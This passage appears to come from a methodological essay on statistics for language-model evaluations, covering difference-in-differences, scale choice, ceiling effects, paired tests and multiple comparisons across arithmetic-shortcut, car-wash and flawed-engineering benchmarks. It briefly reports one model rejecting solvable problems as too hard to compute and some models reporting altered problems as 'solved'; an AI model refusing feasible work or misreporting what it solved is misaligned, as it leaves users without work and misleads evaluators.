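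An error like this can make a perfectly selective model look like one that is always cautious. The model would score 100% on Active questions and about 0% on Removed ones, for a balanced accuracy of about 50%. HOB's judge received a note when the constraint was absent, but it still agreed least with human graders on those items.

### What forced choice and selected items leave out

CORE-100 makes models choose between two named actions, so a program can read the answers without a judge. At least 99.3% of responses followed the format. But the question about getting to the car wash mentions driving, which may help a model that would not have thought of it if a user had only asked for the best way to get there.

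Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, found a large difference between choosing an answer and producing one. They gave models definitions and looked at words that a model failed to produce in 21 attempts. Among English words with a clear result, for every word the models couldn't pick from four options, there were about 11 they could. Some of this was probably inference from the definition, because when the researchers replaced the right word with a plausible wrong one, models chose the wrong word 28% to 41% of the time. Likewise, asking a model whether to use a shortcut or long multiplication could show that it recognises the shortcut, but not that it would think of the shortcut unprompted.

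Selecting items by human agreement makes the right answers clearer but leaves out the disputed cases where judgement may be hardest. It also inflates the human benchmark, because the rule for keeping a pair guaranteed that raters' selectivity on it was at least 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Raters' average selectivity on CORE-100 was 0.867, slightly below DeepSeek V4 Pro's 0.876, but because of this selection the difference doesn't show that the model is better than people. A fairer comparison would use raters who had no part in choosing the pairs.

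### Scoring the choice of strategy

For a strategy, pA becomes the share of strong versions on which the model uses the shortcut, and pR the share of controls on which it does. The shortcut-use rates that Zhuang and colleagues report for four-digit numbers give these selectivities, in percentage points:

| Model | Neutral prompt | Shortcut prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 20 − 1 = 19 | 68 − 70 = −2 |
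| Qwen3-8B | 37 − 25 = 12 | 86 − 88 = −2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 − 18 = 9 | 77 − 78 = −1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31 − 24 = 7 | 78 − 69 = 9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 39 − 33 = 6 | 86 − 92 = −6 |

The paired score suggests that, with the shortcut prompt, four of the five models stopped distinguishing between strong versions and controls, at least by the judge's labels. GPT-4.1-mini's balanced score fell from 59.5% to 49%, about what it would get by choosing at random. A one-sided score would instead suggest that the prompt greatly improved every model's choice of strategy.

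These figures are less clear than the car-wash results. Some of SenseMath's controls have easy routes too, so a "shortcut" on a control may have been a sensible choice. The two kinds of mistake also have different consequences. Someone who walks to the car wash can't wash the car, but long multiplication on 98 × 14 still gives the right answer, just more slowly. A researcher who cares mainly about wrong answers could give controls more weight, but should choose the weights before seeing the results.

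A response to a control shouldn't earn credit just because it contains no shortcut, since it may have stopped before the model did anything useful, for example because it reached a length limit. *Asking Earns Nothing* (2026) deals with a similar problem in models that use software tools, which should act when they have the information they need and hold back when they don't. A model that merely stalled would look cautious, so the study checked the replies in which models held back. In 86.5% of them, the model asked for the missing information or reported that a function was unavailable. The equivalent check for arithmetic is whether the response contains a finished calculation.

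Choosing well and answering correctly also need separate scores. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) tests whether models answer when a text contains enough information and decline when it doesn't. Llama-3.2-1B made the right decision on both members of 23% of pairs, but only in 6% did it also give the correct answer. Similarly, a model could use the shortcut for 98 × 14, not use it for 73 × 14, and still get both products wrong.

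## Estimating the effect of the strategy and its uncertainty

With eight-digit numbers, SenseMath's shortcut prompt raised GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on strong items from 80% to 95%. Zhuang and colleagues present this 15-point gain as their main evidence that capable models can use shortcuts when encouraged. But the same prompt raised accuracy on controls, where shortcuts aren't supposed to work, from 65% to 83%. The gain on controls was 3 points larger than the gain on strong items, but it should have been much smaller if the gain on strong items came from shortcuts that only those items allow.

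The *difference in differences* is the change a prompt produces on strong versions minus the change it produces on control versions, which here is 15 − 18 = −3 points. Economists estimate the effect of a policy the same way, by subtracting the change in a place that didn't adopt it from the change in a place that did. In SenseMath, the change on controls serves as an estimate of how much the prompt affects performance in ways other than encouraging useful shortcuts, such as by making responses shorter.

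Three cases show how differently the same kind of number can arise:

| | Strong: neutral → shortcut prompt | Control: neutral → shortcut prompt | Difference in differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, 8 digits | 80 → 95 | 65 → 83 | −3 |
| Qwen3-30B, 8 digits | 57 → 74 | 47 → 52 | +12 |
| Qwen3-8B, 16 digits | 56 → 56 | 50 → 34 | +16 |

Zhuang and colleagues published the accuracies but didn't calculate the last column. They say that GPT-4.1-mini "genuinely improves its reasoning". If so, the 15 points measure a general benefit of the prompt and are poor evidence that the model used the shortcuts in the strong items. Alternatively, the imperfect controls may have allowed shortcuts too.

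Qwen3-30B's result is what we would expect if the prompt helped mainly by encouraging useful shortcuts. Zhuang and colleagues call the patterns of both Qwen3-30B and GPT-4o-mini "more selective".

Qwen3-8B has the largest difference in differences of the three, but the prompt didn't help it at all. The whole 16 points come from worse performance on the controls. Zhuang and colleagues conclude that this model tries shortcuts indiscriminately and can't carry them out on harder versions, and the results fit that explanation. Researchers should always report the two changes as well as the difference between them, because a reader who saw only "+16" would probably think the prompt was a success.

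The same calculation for every model and length, with the strong change first and the control change second, gives:

| Model | 2 digits | 4 digits | 8 digits | 16 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1 − 1 = 0 | 8 − 7 = 1 | 15 − 18 = −3 | 12 − 9 = 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4 − 2 = 2 | 6 − (−2) = 8 | 7 − 7 = 0 | 3 − 5 = −2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0 − 2 = −2 | 5 − 0 = 5 | 17 − 5 = 12 | 12 − 13 = −1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 − (−3) = 4 | −2 − (−12) = 10 | 0 − (−7) = 7 | 0 − (−16) = 16 |
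| Llama-3.1-8B | −8 − (−12) = 4 | −7 − (−3) = −4 | −5 − (−1) = −4 | 4 − 9 = −5 |

Each published accuracy is a whole number, so rounding could change any of these results by up to 2 points.

The table doesn't quite match the paper's text. The text gives the largest gain as 15 points and the largest harm to controls as 12, but in the table Qwen3-30B gained 17 points at eight digits and Qwen3-8B lost 16 points on controls at sixteen digits. The text also says that Llama-3.1-8B got worse on every version. This is true of its averages, but at sixteen digits it improved on all three versions.

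A few categories may account for much of the headline gain. At eight digits, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy rose from 32% to 84% on comparing fractions by their distance from a familiar value, and by 26 points on ruling out options. If these figures are for strong items, the two categories contribute (52 + 26) / 8 = 9.75 of the 15 points. Calculating the difference in differences for each category would show whether these gains were specific to strong items, but the results would need cautious interpretation because each category has only 50 families at each length. Zhuang and colleagues attribute a 2-point fall for GPT-4o-mini in one category to rounding errors, but 2 points is a single item out of 50.

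### The answer depends on the scale

GPT-4.1-mini gained more points on the controls than on the strong items, but it eliminated a larger share of its errors on the strong items. Its score rose from 80% to 95% on the strong items, which removed three-quarters of the errors, and from 65% to 83% on the controls, which removed about half. Zhuang and colleagues use the share of errors removed when they compare categories.

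Statisticians often use a third measure, the *log-odds*. The odds are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. On strong items, GPT-4.1-mini's odds rose from 80/20 = 4 to 95/5 = 19, a factor of 4.75. On controls, they rose from 65/35 = 1.86 to 83/17 = 4.88, a factor of 2.63. The logarithms of these factors are 1.56 and 0.97, so the difference in differences is +0.59.

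| | Percentage points | Share of errors removed | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, 8 digits | −3 | 75% − 51% = +24 | +0.59 |
| Qwen3-30B, 8 digits | +12 | 40% − 9% = +30 | +0.56 |
| Qwen3-8B, 16 digits | +16 | 0% − (−32%) = +32 | +0.66 |

In percentage points the three cases look completely different, and in log-odds they are almost the same.

Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, analyse the same problem in psychology. People are more likely to believe a statement they have seen before, and in percentage points the effect is usually larger for ambiguous statements than for very plausible or implausible ones. In Aktepe and Heck's model, people judge a statement true when a hidden, noisy feeling of truth passes a threshold, and repetition adds a fixed amount to that feeling. With the numbers from one of their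 illustrations, repetition raises belief in an ambiguous statement from 50% to 79%, but in a very plausible one only from 97.7% to 99.7%. They fitted models like this to two earlier experiments and found that a constant effect on the feeling of truth could explain the uneven effects in the data.

When the two changes go in opposite directions, a difference in differences remains on any scale that keeps scores in the same order. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* makes this point about genes that raise a trait in one environment and lower it in another. In SenseMath, for example, GPT-4o-mini at four digits gains 6 points on strong items and loses 2 on controls. The difference for Qwen3-8B at sixteen digits also remains on any such scale, because its score doesn't change on one version and falls on the other.

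The method assumes that, without the policy, both places would have changed by the same amount, which economists call *parallel trends*. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) warns that it is often not obvious why this should hold on the researcher's chosen scale. *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (Roth and Sant'Anna, 2020) shows that the assumption holds on every order-preserving scale essentially only when the population consists of one group that gets the treatment as if at random and another whose outcomes are stable over time.

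A benchmark should start from a prompt under which the versions score about the same, because whichever version then ends up higher has gained more on any scale. The neutral prompt is a poor starting point because models already use some shortcuts under it, which helps to raise strong scores. The computation prompt is better at four digits, where GPT-4.1-mini scored 91% on strong items and 90% on controls. Switching to the shortcut prompt raised its strong score by 5 points and lowered its control score by 7, a difference in differences of 12 points that no rescaling can remove. This is much better evidence than the headline gain for the claim that shortcuts work better for the model on strong items. It is still imperfect, because the computation prompt also makes the model more careful, and care may help more on controls.

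A researcher who wants to know how many more right answers a prompt produces should measure the effect in percentage points. For a claim about how the model works, there is usually no good reason to prefer one scale, so it makes sense to choose one in advance, report the effect on another as well, and be wary of any conclusion that holds on only one of them.

### Ceilings, floors and guessing

With two-digit numbers, GPT-4.1-mini scored at least 99% on both versions under both prompts. Its difference in differences of 0 is therefore uninformative, because the scores left little room for any other value. Qwen3-30B's −2 at the same length is also uninformative. Its strong score was already 100%, so only its control score could improve, and it rose from 98% to 100%.

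Scores near a ceiling also make the results look more precise than they are. *Robustness of statistical methods*, a simulation study, finds that as more scores reach the top or bottom of a scale, the measured difference between two groups shrinks towards zero and its confidence interval narrows. Statistical tests can then favour the conclusion that the groups are equivalent when they aren't. For GPT-4.1-mini at two digits, the standard formula gives an error of about 0.7 points, compared with 3 to 5 points at longer lengths. The two-digit test was too easy to reveal an effect of the shortcut, so the small error is not strong evidence that there is none.

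At the other end, a model that guesses among four options scores 25%. Suppose that a model can solve a share k of the items and guesses on the rest. Its score is then k + 0.25 × (1 − k), so:

k = (score − 0.25) / 0.75

When Qwen3-8B's score on sixteen-digit controls fell by about a third, from 50% to 34%, the share of them it could solve fell by nearly two-thirds, from 33% to 12%.

This correction multiplies every difference in percentage points by 4/3, so it can't change the sign of a difference. For example, −3 becomes −4. In log-odds, its effect depends on how close the scores are to 25%. GPT-4.1-mini's result falls only from 0.59 to 0.53, but Qwen3-8B's nearly doubles, from 0.66 to 1.30.

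The true floor can also be above or below 25%. It falls when responses run out of room before giving an answer, because those score zero, and it rises when a model with a roughly right answer can rule out distant options. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, found that when a small Qwen model got a product wrong, it was off by 1.1% on average. If the options were 5% apart, such a model could often pick the right one without calculating the product correctly.

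Ceiling effects are now the bigger problem. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting got 97.8% of multiplications right to 15 significant digits. A model with that score on 400 controls would make about nine mistakes. Even with a perfect shortcut, its accuracy on the strong versions could then be at most 2.2 percentage points higher than on the controls.

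One remedy is to stop the model from writing out its reasoning. GPT-5 scored 14.2% on multiplication at the lowest reasoning setting. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that without written reasoning, most models solve over 90% of three-digit multiplications but frontier models cannot solve five-digit ones, so it tests them on four-digit numbers. However, preventing written reasoning changes what is being measured, because a model that would have written "100 × 14 − 2 × 14" may not be able to do the same calculation silently.

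A researcher could also try several lengths and keep those at which the model gets perhaps 50% to 80% of the controls right. To keep the numbers short, a researcher could measure the length of correct responses instead of accuracy, or study small models. Bolton and colleagues gave five small models 16,991 multiplications, none harder than a three-digit number times a four-digit one, and allowed them to write only the answer. The models' scores ranged from 25% to 61%.

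### How much of the gap strategy choice can explain

The shortcut-use rates limit how much of the gap between versions under a single prompt can come from the model choosing the shortcut more often when it is available. With four-digit numbers under the neutral prompt, GPT-4o-mini scored 78% on strong items and 65% on controls, and the judge found shortcuts in 27% and 18% of its responses, respectively.

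If the model can only use the shortcut or compute the answer, its choice between them can explain no more of the gap than the difference in shortcut use, which is 9 of the 13 points here. At least 4 points must then come from a strategy working better on the strong items, because the shortcut is valid there or the items are easier to compute.

The model's scores make the limit much tighter. For the effect to reach 9 points, shortcuts would always have to be right and computation always wrong, but then GPT-4o-mini would have scored only 27% on strong items, and it scored 78%. Even if every shortcut on a strong item was right, the model must have computed 70% of the remaining strong items correctly to reach that score, since 0.27 + 0.73 × 0.70 = 0.78. The shortcut's advantage over computation is therefore at most 30 points on strong items and, by the same reasoning, at most 43 points on controls.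 Kitagawa's formula multiplies the difference in shortcut use (0.09) by the average of the two advantages (at most 36.4 points), so the effect is at most 3.3 points.

| Model, 4 digits, neutral prompt | Gap in accuracy | Difference in shortcut use | Most that choice can explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13 | 9 | 3.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 19 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 12 | 6 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9 | 12 | 5.3 |
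| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 7 | 3.7 |

For GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-8B, the simple limit is larger than the gap, so only the tighter limit shows that choice of strategy cannot explain the whole gap. For four of the five models, more than half of the gap must come from something other than choice. Even these limits are generous, because they assume that shortcuts never failed on the controls.

These estimates depend on the judge's labels. If the judge missed a third of GPT-4o-mini's shortcuts on strong items and none on controls, the model actually used shortcuts on about 40% of strong items, and the simple limit rises from 9 points to 22.

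The limits also apply only to the decomposition, which counts net changes. GPT-4o-mini could have switched strategies between versions in 9% to 45% of families, so the causal effect of choice could exceed 9 points.

### Standard errors and pairing

Another set of 400 families would have given slightly different scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for the *standard error*, the typical size of such chance variation. For a proportion p of n items, it is:

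SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

A score of 80% on 400 items has a standard error of 2.0 points. The difference in differences for GPT-4.1-mini combines four scores, with standard errors of 1.1, 2.0, 1.9 and 2.4 points. If they are independent, we square these, add them up and take the square root, which gives 3.8 points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way:

| | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
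|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, 8 digits | −3 | 3.8 | −10 to 4 |
| Qwen3-30B, 8 digits | 12 | 4.8 | 3 to 21 |
| Qwen3-8B, 16 digits | 16 | 4.9 | 6 to 26 |

GPT-4.1-mini's gains on the two versions are each far too large to be due to chance, but we can't tell which gain is larger. We can't tell in log-odds either, since the estimated difference between the gains is 0.59 with a standard error of 0.31.

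These intervals treat the four scores as if they came from unrelated items, although the model answered the same items under both prompts. An item that is hard under one prompt is usually hard under the other, so much of the luck in drawing hard or easy items cancels out. To take advantage of this, a researcher can calculate one number for each family:

(strong under shortcut prompt − strong under neutral) − (control under shortcut prompt − control under neutral)

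Each answer counts as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. A family where the prompt corrects the strong answer and leaves the control answer unchanged scores +1. The average family score equals the earlier difference in differences, and its standard error is the standard deviation of the family scores divided by √400. If results under the two prompts were correlated at 0.4, and strong and control results were unrelated, GPT-4.1-mini's standard error would fall from 3.8 to 3.0 points. A researcher would still need about 3,000 families to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points.

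NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 announcement from the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. SenseMath's models ran at temperature 0, which largely removes randomness from their answers, so there is little uncertainty about their accuracy on the benchmark's own items. The intervals above describe the uncertainty about similar items, because a claim about a model's strategies has to apply to those too.

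Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because doing so changes the model's behaviour and can increase the differences between questions. It is better to keep the normal setting, ask each question several times and average the scores. In an example where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, asking each one four times halves the variance, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

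### Paired tests on impossible problems

*Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) provides a good example of paired tests planned in advance. Yang and Wang wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair has a consistent version and a "flawed twin" that changes one fact to make the situation impossible. In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push up on it but can't pull it down, and the loads make the left end rise by 3.49 mm. The consistent version gives a gauge reading that agrees with this, while the flawed twin gives the end's movement as 2.84 mm downward.

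Two independent methods had to agree on every answer to within one part in a million. The 14 models weren't told that a problem might be flawed, but each reply had to end with a status of "solved" or "cannot solve". A model rejected a problem if it chose "cannot solve" or withheld an answer.

The consistent versions help avoid mistaking a refusal for evidence that the model noticed the flaw. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 of the flawed versions, but it also rejected 14 of the consistent ones, each time on the grounds that the calculation was too hard to do by hand.

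Yang and Wang used *McNemar's test* to compare two models on the same problems. The test ignores every problem on which both models got the same result. If the models are equally good, each remaining problem is equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. Claude Opus 5 rejected 15 flawed twins that the older Opus 4.8 didn't, and Opus 4.8 rejected one that Opus 5 didn't. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 1 in 16 tosses is 2 × (1 + 16) / 2¹⁶, or about 0.0005. For Sonnet 5.5 and Sonnet 5 the split was 18 to 0, and the chance of a split that uneven is 2 / 2¹⁸, or about 0.000008.

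Yang and Wang specified six comparisons after scoring the first nine pairs but before the other 21 existed, and they used only those 21 pairs for the main tests. After Holm's correction for six tests, the two p-values were 0.0026 and 0.00005.

A newer model might reject more flawed problems only because it is better at mechanics. Yang and Wang therefore repeated the tests using only the pairs whose consistent version both models had solved. The splits were 13 to 1 for Opus and 9 to 0 for Sonnet, and both differences remained significant. They describe this check as exploratory because they selected the pairs by how the models performed.

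They repeated the comparison about a day later. Opus 5, which had rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the 30 flawed twins in earlier runs, rejected only 12, and its lead over Opus 4.8 on the 21 pairs shrank to 2 to 0. The prompts and the reported model name were the same. Yang and Wang can't tell whether the company changed the model or its behaviour varies more than three runs had shown. The Sonnet gap remained, although a usage limit left only 10 of the 21 pairs for that test. A tiny p-value shows that a gap in one set of responses is unlikely to be due to chance, but not that the gap will appear in a later run. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for analysing evaluations, warns that a model's scores can differ between two runs by more than the reported gap between two models.

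A rejection score can also undercount the flaws a model noticed. In the first round, Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 flawed twins. All 12 replies pointed out the flaw, but in 11 of them the model solved a corrected problem and reported the original as "solved". When Yang and Wang offered "flawed" as a status, with a space to name the defect, Opus 4.8 rejected all 30 flawed twins, up from 9, but solved only 19 of the consistent versions, down from 24.

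For SenseMath, McNemar's test could compare a model's strong and control answers within families, or its answers to the same items under two prompts. The published averages aren't enough to run the test, because they don't show which answers changed between right and wrong. The test also compares only two conditions at a time, so for the difference in differences, a researcher can instead count the families with scores above and below zero and apply the same coin-toss calculation.

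### Families that share a template

The families may not be independent. SenseMath uses each of its 400 templates at four different digit lengths, and a template with an unusually good shortcut at four digits probably has one at eight digits too. Treating all 1,600 families as independent would then make the standard error too small.

If each group contains m families whose scores have a correlation of r, the variance is larger by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1) × r. Qwen3-8B's average difference in differences over the four lengths is 9.25 points, with a standard error of 2.1 if all the families are independent. With four families per template and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.9 and the standard error is 2.9, so the average would still be more than three standard errors from zero. None of the other four models has an average more than two standard errors from zero, even before this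 adjustment.

The adjustment can be much larger. Miller found that allowing for groups made the standard error 3.05 times larger on a reading test with many questions about each passage, and 1.88 times larger on a maths test that repeats each problem in several languages. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. To correct for this, it resamples whole questions rather than their individual paraphrases. For SenseMath, this would mean drawing 400 templates at random, with repeats allowed, keeping every family from each, and recalculating the result. Doing this thousands of times shows how much the result varies.

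Templates in the same category also share a shortcut. Templates can serve as the groups for a claim about these eight shortcuts, but a claim about shortcuts in general rests on only eight examples. Yang and Wang's 30 pairs likewise came from only five designs. The newer model did better in all five, for both Opus and Sonnet, but a coin-toss test with five tosses can't give a probability below 2 / 2⁵ = 0.0625. With SenseMath's eight categories, the minimum is 0.008.

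### Mixed-effects models

A *mixed-effects model* can handle pairing and groups together. For one language model in SenseMath, it could be:

log-odds of a right answer = a + b × strong + c × prompt + d × (strong × prompt) + template effect + item effect

Here "strong" is 1 for strong items and 0 for controls, and "prompt" is 1 for the shortcut prompt and 0 for the neutral one. The number d is the difference in differences in log-odds. The last two terms allow templates and items to differ in difficulty, and the model estimates how much they differ.

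Leaving out the item effect loses precision that pairing would provide. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six language models on 1,497 shared questions. When the analysis allowed only for differences between subjects, the standard error of a comparison was 1.57 points. Adding an effect for each question reduced it to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from simple paired differences.

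According to NIST's announcement, such models can give narrower intervals than simple averages but require more assumptions. One of these is the choice of scale. A researcher who fits the formula above has chosen log-odds, perhaps without noticing, and could report that the shortcut prompt helped GPT-4.1-mini more on strong items even though its score rose by fewer points on them. Converting the result back into percentages shows the smaller gain. The model also works poorly when a score is 100%, because the log-odds are then infinite, and it doesn't account for guessing unless the researcher adds a floor of 25%.

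### Many comparisons

SenseMath's results give 20 differences in differences, one for each combination of model and length. Even if the prompt had the same effect on both versions in every case, about one of the 20 would be significant at the 5% level by chance. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions and tested all six pairs of models. In 19% of the simulations, at least one pair appeared to differ. Multiplying each p-value by six (the Bonferroni correction) reduced this to 4%.

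If the scores are treated as independent, Qwen3-30B's 12-point result at eight digits has a p-value of 0.013, which isn't significant after correction for 20 tests. Only Qwen3-8B's 16-point result at sixteen digits remains significant, with a corrected p-value of 0.0011 × 20 = 0.02. Rounding in the published scores could change that, because a true figure of 14 points would give a corrected p-value of 0.09.

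Highlighting the largest gain in the abstract is also a problem, because the largest of 20 noisy results is probably partly luck. It is better to name one comparison before running the test, such as the average difference in differences over all lengths where controls score between 40% and 90%, and to treat the rest as exploratory. Some of SenseMath's other results might be significant after the correction if the item-level responses were reanalysed with pairing. Judging from the published table, the best-supported effect of the shortcut prompt is that it made Qwen3-8B worse on the controls.

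## Using the weak version to test for a graded effect

A strong version and a control give only one comparison, and a weak version adds a prediction to test. If the shortcut causes the gap in scores, the model's score on the weak version should fall between the other two, because the shortcut saves only part of the work there. Medical researchers call this pattern a *dose-response relationship*. It is evidence against any confound that affects strong versions but not weak ones, such as a set of products the model has memorised.

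The weak version, 93 × 14, suits this test well because long multiplication involves carrying at the same points as in 98 × 14 and 73 × 14, and all three answers have four digits.

### When the prediction follows

Take the invented model from earlier, which scores 80% on strong versions and 61% on controls, and suppose it computes with the same 70% accuracy on weak versions. Its score there depends on how it uses the shortcut:

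| Behaviour on weak versions | Tries the shortcut | Accuracy when it does | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets some benefit | 35% | 80% | 73.5% |
| Always computes | 0% | – | 70% |
| Is tempted into error | 60% | 50% | 58% |

In the last row, the shortcut works more often on weak problems than on controls (50% against 40%), but the weak score is still lower because the model tries the shortcut twice as often (60% against 30%). This could easily happen with 93 × 14, where 100 × 14 is a tempting start but leaves more work, and so more chances for error. So a weak score outside the expected range is not good evidence against the shortcut explanation.

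A model that chooses its strategy well can also fail to show a graded effect. If it computes whenever the shortcut isn't clearly worthwhile, it will score 70% on both controls and weak versions and 80% on strong versions. The shortcut still causes the whole 10-point gap.

So the prediction follows only if the shortcut's accuracy on weak versions is intermediate, the model tries the shortcut about as often on them as on the other versions, and all three versions are equally hard to compute. The last condition matters most, because difficulty may change in step with the shortcut's usefulness. *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026) reports a graded side effect of altering a model's internal activity, at several strengths, to induce states such as gratitude. A separate measure of the intended state changed steadily with strength, but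 the share of usable responses also fell, to 72% for gratitude at the strongest setting. A trend in any other outcome could come partly from the loss of responses.

Averaging across categories can also produce an intermediate score. If the invented model scores the same on weak versions as on strong ones in four of SenseMath's categories, and the same as on controls in the other four, it will average 70.5% on weak versions, although no category shows a partial effect.

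### SenseMath's weak versions

Under the neutral prompt, accuracy on SenseMath is highest on the strong version, lower on the weak version and lowest on the control in 9 of the 20 combinations of model and digit length, or in 12 if ties count.

That is weaker support than it seems. In 16 of the combinations, no scores are tied and the strong score is above the control score. The weak score is above the control score in 11 of these (between the two in 9 and above both in 2) and below both in the other 5. If weak versions were no easier than controls, the weak score would still be above the control score in about 8 of the 16 by chance.

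The averages for the five models are more informative:

| Digits | Strong | Weak | Control | How far weak is from control to strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93.2 | 92.4 | 92.0 | Too close to tell |
| 4 | 74.8 | 71.4 | 64.0 | 69% |
| 8 | 68.8 | 58.6 | 55.4 | 24% |
| 16 | 59.2 | 45.0 | 44.0 | 7% |

At four digits the weak versions behave much like strong ones, and at sixteen they behave like controls. Each difference between neighbouring columns is uncertain by 3 to 7 points either way, depending on how much the models fail on the same items. So the weak score is not clearly separate from both the strong and control scores at any single length. Averaging the three longer lengths gives 68 for strong, 58 for weak and 54 for control, which looks like a graded effect but hides how the weak versions' behaviour changes with length.

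One possible reason is that the shortcut in the weak version saves a smaller share of the work as the numbers get longer. Suppose a weak factor is about 7% below a power of ten. For 93 × 14, the shortcut leaves 7 × 14, which takes two single-digit products instead of four. For 93,418,276 times another eight-digit number, it leaves a multiplication by 6,581,724, which takes 56 products instead of 64. The saving is a half at two digits, a quarter at four, an eighth at eight and a sixteenth at sixteen. A strong factor such as 99,999,998 leaves only a multiplication by 2, so its saving grows with length.

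Zhuang and colleagues claim only for strong versions that the shortcut still works on longer numbers, and they don't give the rule that generates weak versions. If the program had kept the shortfall from a round number to one digit, as in 99,999,993, the weak scores would probably have stayed close to the strong ones.

"Weak" must also mean different things in different categories. In near-cancellation, a weak version could leave a two-digit number to add instead of a one-digit number. In option elimination, it could let a model rule out two of the four options, which raises the chance of guessing correctly from 25% to 50% without any computation. In estimation, the estimate is either closest to the right option or it isn't, so a "half-useful" shortcut may be one that works completely on half the items. Results for each category would show which of these patterns produced the average.

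### Graded difficulty and shortcut use

The computation prompt can also show whether difficulty is graded across the versions. At four digits, GPT-4.1-mini scored 91%, 90% and 90% on the strong, weak and control versions, as a designer would hope. At eight digits it scored 60%, 54% and 29%. The judge found shortcuts in only 1% of the weak responses and none of the control responses, so unless it missed many, something else almost certainly caused the 25-point gap between those two versions. The weak items may be easier to compute, or quicker to finish within the length limit. Either would help produce the graded scores at eight digits under the neutral prompt (80%, 72% and 65%).

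Shortcut use doesn't follow the expected order. Under the shortcut prompt, it was lowest on the weak versions in at least 14 of the 20 combinations, although accuracy ran in the predicted order in 17 of the 20, counting ties. With four-digit numbers, GPT-4.1-mini's results were:

| | Strong | Weak | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut use, neutral prompt | 20% | 4% | 1% |
| Accuracy, neutral prompt | 88% | 89% | 76% |
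| Shortcut use, shortcut prompt | 68% | 50% | 70% |
| Accuracy, shortcut prompt | 96% | 94% | 83% |

Under the neutral prompt, the weak score is 13 points above the control score. Even if every detected shortcut on a weak item turned a wrong answer into a right one, shortcuts would account for only 4 of those points.

On weak versions, the models may have computed the answer because a partly useful shortcut saved too little work, which would be fairly sensible. On controls, they may have fallen back on rough estimates because they had no shortcut. But the judge alone could also produce this pattern, because it may miss exact shortcuts, and shortcuts on weak versions involve more exact calculation. The human check of the judge covered only strong and control responses, so it can't show which explanation is right.

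Changes between prompts offer another test, since the shortcut prompt's benefit should shrink from strong to weak to control. Averaged over the four lengths, the changes in percentage points were:

| Model | Strong | Weak | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | +9.0 | +8.0 | +8.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +5.0 | +5.8 | +3.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | +8.5 | +7.0 | +5.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.3 | −8.3 | −9.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.0 | −4.0 | −1.8 |

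Only the two Qwen models show the predicted order, and differences of less than about 4 points could be due to chance. The prompt lowered Qwen3-8B's score almost as much on weak versions as on controls. At four digits, its weak score fell from 70% to 55%, a slightly larger drop than on controls. Having a partly useful shortcut seems to have done almost nothing to limit this model's losses, which fits the case where a shortcut leads a model into error.

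### Varying the strength of a misleading cue

Li and colleagues used their car-wash questions and similar problems to test the prediction that accuracy rises as the misleading cue weakens. They wrote three versions of each of 19 scenarios. In one scenario, the car wash is "literally 50 meters from my front door", "about a 10-minute walk" or "about 2 miles away". Average accuracy across 14 models was 70.0% with the strongest cue, 76.1% with the intermediate cue and 84.3% with the weakest. For 12 of the models, accuracy rose at both steps.

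This is good evidence that distance and similar cues influence the answers, but not that the models notice the constraint more often when the cue is weak. A model that ignored the car and recommended driving only to distant places would show the same trend, because driving is the right answer in all three versions. The printed versions also leave out the statement that the person wants the car washed. Without that statement, walking 50 metres is a reasonable answer, so the trend is easier to interpret than the accuracy.

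Li and colleagues ran a more revealing test in the same study. They asked seven open-weight models about trips of 14 distances, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and measured the log-odds of "walk" against "drive" at each distance. The log-odds show how strongly a model favours one answer, even when its answer doesn't change. The researchers compared trips to a car wash with trips to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense at short distances. If the constraint determined the answer, the car-wash curve would stay on the "drive" side at every distance. If the constraint were only one consideration among several, the curve would fall with distance like the coffee-shop curve, but from a lower starting point.

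The second pattern appeared in all seven models. Qwen3-8B's log-odds for walking 10 metres were 13.8 for coffee and 5.0 for the car wash, and even 5.0 means odds of about 150 to 1 in favour of walking. It switched to driving at 1 kilometre for coffee and at 200 metres for the car wash. GPT-OSS-120B chose to drive to the car wash at every distance, but its log-odds for walking also fell with distance. It got the question right because its preference for walking was weak to begin with, which accuracy alone would not have shown.

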